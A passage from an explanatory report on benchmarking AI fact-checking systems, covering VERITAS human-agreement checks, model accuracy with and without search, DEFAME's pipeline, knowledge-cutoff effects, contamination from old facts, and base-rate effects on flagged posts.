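If the style revealed the answer, both models should have done clearly better on the corrected claims. GPT-5.2 had lower error on them but also lower accuracy, and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse by both measures. This is good evidence that models do not exploit the style without training. As Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge, a model trained on earlier quarters might still learn to do so. Training a classifier on the text alone, as Khatiwada did with captions from Nepal, would test this directly.

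VERITAS also lacks the protection VERITE gets from pairing the same photograph with a true and a false caption, because a corrected claim replaces the false original.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, point out that VERITAS also does not record when each label holds, and neither do the other datasets they compare. A corrected claim is based on an article published after the original claim, so it may contain facts that emerged in between. A system that can search only pages published before the original claim would have no fair way to confirm those facts.

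### What the human check covers

Rothermel and colleagues had at least two people score each of 204 claims. The annotators read the original fact-checking article and answered the same questions as the models. Their verdicts matched the automatic ones for 97.5% of the claims, and the squared error between the two sets of scores was 0.034. Given the sample size, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be between 1% and 6%.

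Because people and models read the same article, the check shows that the software translates rulings reliably, not that the rulings are correct. The reported figure may also overstate agreement on difficult claims. Some of these had already been dropped because the models disagreed on them, and the team discarded human annotations that differed by more than 1.

The models agreed with people less often on whether an image or video was in its proper context (91.3% of 173 items). The correct answer is 0 when a picture is only a loose illustration, but the models sometimes judged the accompanying text instead. The overall score was often still right, because a false text is enough to make the claim compromised.

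Using four models improved the labels. In an earlier check of 66 claims, the error against human scores was 0.042 with all four and 0.086 with GPT-5.2 alone. The integrity scores hardly changed (an error of 0.007) when the team rebuilt 689 claims using Gemini models instead of GPT models for the other stages.

### Results for the two latest quarters

The team ran each system once on the claims from the last quarter of 2025, which is later than the knowledge cutoffs of all the models tested. In the search condition, each system could run up to five searches per claim, restricted to pages from before the claim. Accuracy in this table is based on three possible answers (compromised, intact or uncertain).

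| System | Error without search | Error with search | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.55 | 0.39 | 81.9% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 33.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.65 | 36.9% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.68 | 65.9% | 71.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.97 | 1.04 | 41.8% | 49.6% |
| DEFAME (GPT-5.2) | – | 0.55 | – | 60.4% |
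| Loki (GPT-5.2) | – | 0.86 | – | 61.8% |
| Always uncertain | about 1 | – | about 0% | – |
| Always "compromised" | about 2 | – | about 50% | – |

Accuracy and squared error can rank systems differently. Without search, GPT-5.2 had about half the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash but a lower error, probably because it answered that it was uncertain more often. Search lowered Gemini 3 Pro's error but also its accuracy, which suggests it confused true and false claims less often but left more claims undecided.

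Results were better in the first quarter of 2026, when the team tested newer models. Gemini 3 Flash with search reached a three-way accuracy of 90.5%. Search reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error from 0.45 to 0.18. That is less than half the best figure from the previous quarter, although both the claims and the models had changed. It is still above the 0.10 that Rothermel and colleagues consider acceptable.

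Claims with video were usually the hardest. In the tests on claims from the last quarter of 2025, only Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash processed videos directly. The other models received five evenly spaced still frames without sound, so they could miss a spoken claim or a caption that appeared only between frames.

The results with search may be slightly inflated because date filters are imperfect. In *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting test, human experts found that information from after the cutoff had leaked into 8.6% of events, partly through misdated articles. An additional check of the dates and facts reduced this to 1.6%. VERITAS also filters pages by date, but nobody has published a comparable leakage rate for it.

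### Why a specialized system did worse than plain search

DEFAME comes from the lab that later built VERITAS. According to TU Darmstadt's *Multimodal AI Lab Wins Fact-Checking Challenge* (2024), it is the multimodal successor to InFact, which won the first AVeriTeC contest. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) describes its six steps, which would apply to the Cologne post like this:

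1. Plan. A language model chooses tools, such as a reverse image search for the photograph and a web search for floods in Cologne.
2. Execute. The system runs the tools. Others available to it include an image search and a program that estimates where someone took a photograph.
3. Summarize. The model condenses the results, including the newspaper page from 2013.
4. Develop. It works out what the evidence means for the claim.
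5. Judge. It chooses a verdict. If it cannot decide, it returns to planning, for up to three rounds in total.
6. Justify. It explains the verdict.

On the claims from late 2025, DEFAME with GPT-5.2 had an error of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2 with plain search. Loki, an open-source fact-checking tool, did even worse than DEFAME in that test. In the first quarter of 2026, DEFAME again did worse than plain search with the same models.

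The team did not test why. DEFAME was designed around older models, and its fixed steps may hinder a model that can already plan its own searches. Its summaries may also leave out useful details, as the summaries in the M4FC experiments probably did.

Specialized systems can still outperform general-purpose models if they train on material similar to the test. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that their small system TRENT outperformed commercial models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on posts from X, after training on thousands of other labelled posts from the platform. DEFAME relies on a general-purpose model and had no such training for VERITAS.

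### Errors after the knowledge cutoff

To see how much models rely on memory, Rothermel and colleagues tested them without search on 100 claims from each quarter since 2020. Every model made larger errors on claims newer than its knowledge cutoff. The average error rose from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8, close to the error from always answering 0. Gemini 3 Pro's error rose from below 0.4 to above 0.6.

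Memory of older claims is the most likely explanation for the rise, because it followed each model's own cutoff. If newer claims were just harder, all models should have been affected at the same time. Newer claims also include video more often, but the same rise appeared for text-only claims. Other research is less consistent. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* cites one earlier study that found no abrupt drop at the cutoff and another that found a decline only for true claims.

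Each quarter's claims soon stop being newer than the latest models. The online guide *llm knowledge cutoff dates* lists a cutoff of December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Claims from late 2025 are therefore no longer a safe test for either model, and Claude Fable 5's training data may already include some from early 2026. But the guide lists January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so more than a year of VERITAS claims would be new to that model.

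### Better results on the newest image-text claims

The AVerImaTeC contest appears to show the opposite pattern. Cao and colleagues split its test claims into those from before and after January 2025, the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the winning team used. The table gives each system's contest score.

| Team | 330 older claims | 22 newest claims |
|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | 53.3% | 72.7% |
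| ADA-AGGR | 53.0% | 63.6% |
| CTU AIC | 33.3% | 54.5% |
| XxP | 25.5% | 27.3% |
| REVEAL | 24.2% | 13.6% |
| fv | 14.9% | 27.3% |
| Baseline | 10.9% | 18.2% |

Six of the seven systems did better on the newest claims. Cao and colleagues think this is because evidence about recent events is more plentiful and easier to find. Older pages may have moved or disappeared.

The sample is very small. HUMANE got credit for 16 of the 22 claims, so a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 52% to 87%, which includes its score on the older claims. The agreement between systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same 22 claims. If these happened to be easy, most systems would score higher on them than on the older claims. The date separating older from newer claims also may not match the training cutoffs of the other teams' models.

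The two findings are compatible because the systems had different access to evidence. The VERITAS experiment removed search, so a model had to rely on what it had learned before its cutoff. The AVerImaTeC systems received documents about each claim, so better evidence could make up for what a model had not learned in training.

Without search, Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher error on claims from early 2026 (0.45) than across the sample of all quarters (0.36). With search, its error was lower on the newest claims (0.18) than across all quarters (0.31). Gemini 3 Flash did worse on the newest claims even with search, with an accuracy of 90.5% compared with 94.1% across all quarters.

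### When a new claim repeats old facts

A claim can be new even though the facts needed to check it are old. In November 2025, a rumor spread that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. A model trained before then could not have seen the rumor, but its training data could have included the facts that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30, which are enough to show that he would be ineligible.

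Another example in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* is the claim that an English town had canceled its New Year's fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The fact check appeared in December 2025, but the cancellation happened in Scarborough in 2022, and the BBC reported it at the time.

To estimate how common this is, the researchers collected 901 English claims that fact-checkers had examined in the last quarter of 2025. VERITAS was not yet available to them, so they followed a similar procedure to build their own collection. They then tested each claim in three steps:

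1. A model writes a fact-checking article about the claim from memory.
2. GPT-4o mini extracts the evidence from this article and from the journalist's article.
3. A program matches the two sets of evidence, using the same one-to-one method as AVeriTeC. It measures similarity once with METEOR and twice with embeddings. If all three scores exceed their thresholds, the claim counts as potentially contaminated for that model.

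The researchers then ran DEFAME with each model and open web search. The table compares its macro-F1 on the potentially contaminated claims with that on the others. The last column covers only the 154 claims that none of the three measures flagged for any model.

| Model | Potentially contaminated claims | Macro-F1 on those claims | Macro-F1 on the others | Macro-F1 on the 154 strictly selected claims |
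|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1% | 57.7% | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.0% | 56.4% | 46.8% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.1% | 61.2% | 49.9% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 29.3% | 57.5% | 47.2% | 47.0% |
| Always "refuted" | – | – | – | 27.0% |

Every model did better on the potentially contaminated claims, by 2 to 11 points of macro-F1, even though all of them could search the web. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant for four of the six models. This shows that web search does not remove the advantage of having the facts in the training data.

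The ranking changed too. Gemini 3 Flash did best on the potentially contaminated claims and GPT-5.2 on the others. However, GPT-5.2 led DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro by only about 0.3 points, which is too little to establish which of the three is best at checking new claims.

On the strictly selected claims, every macro-F1 score was below 56%. The highest accuracy was 63.6%, lower than the 68.2% achieved by always answering "refuted". These claims are a severe test because the selection removes everything that looks familiar to any of the models.

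The experiment measured only whether the model produces similar evidence, so "contamination" here covers two cases that the method could not separate. The model may have memorized the verdict, which gives it an unfair advantage in a test. It may instead have combined facts, such as a birth year and a rule in the Constitution, which is part of a fact-checker's job and something a newsroom would want.

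Claims about well-known facts may also be easier to check by searching. With Qwen3.5, DEFAME switched to a new aspect of the topic 0.89 times per potentially contaminated claim and 1.24 times per other claim. The researchers interpret this as the model relying on memory as a shortcut, but a shorter search could also mean that good evidence was near the top of the results. Some of the difference in scores may therefore be due to some claims being easier to check.

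The estimates are also approximate because they depend on approximate labels. The researchers set the embedding thresholds by comparing them with human judgments of 180 claims, and the two embedding measures agreed with those judgments only 76% and 82% of the time. Qwen3.5's knowledge cutoff is unknown, so its higher share may include events from late 2025 that were in its training data.

The findings still weaken the assumption that a claim is new to a model just because its date is recent. They suggest reporting VERITAS results separately for claims that depend on new events and claims that depend on old facts. Gemini 3 Pro was 81.9% accurate without search on claims from late 2025, which may be partly because many of those claims depended on old facts. Some false claims are also implausible enough for a model to guess that they are false.

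### From a balanced test to ordinary posts

Each quarter of VERITAS has equal numbers of intact and compromised claims, so it tests both fairly. But the share of false posts on a real platform may be very different, and how far a user can trust a warning depends on that share.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 posts are false and a checker is right 90% of the time on both true and false posts. It flags 45 of the 50 false posts, but also 95 of the 950 true ones, so only 32% of the 140 flagged posts are false. The next table shows how this result changes with the share of false posts.

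| False posts among 1,000 | False posts flagged | True posts flagged | Share of flagged posts that are false | Share of unflagged posts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |
| 950 | 855 | 5 | 99.4% | 68% |

The last row resembles the claims that professional fact-checkers choose to examine. In that row, almost all the flagged posts are false, but so are most of the posts that the checker passes. On a platform where 5% of posts are false, the checker could help journalists decide what to look at first, since the 140 flagged posts would contain 90% of the false ones. If the platform automatically labelled all 140 "false", it would wrongly label 95 true posts.

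At that 5% rate, a checker that catches 90% of the false posts would also have to clear about 95% of the true ones for even half of its flags to be right. VERITAS is not well suited to measuring whether a system can do that, because nearly all its true claims are corrected versions of false ones, and these corrections may be harder or easier to judge than ordinary true posts.
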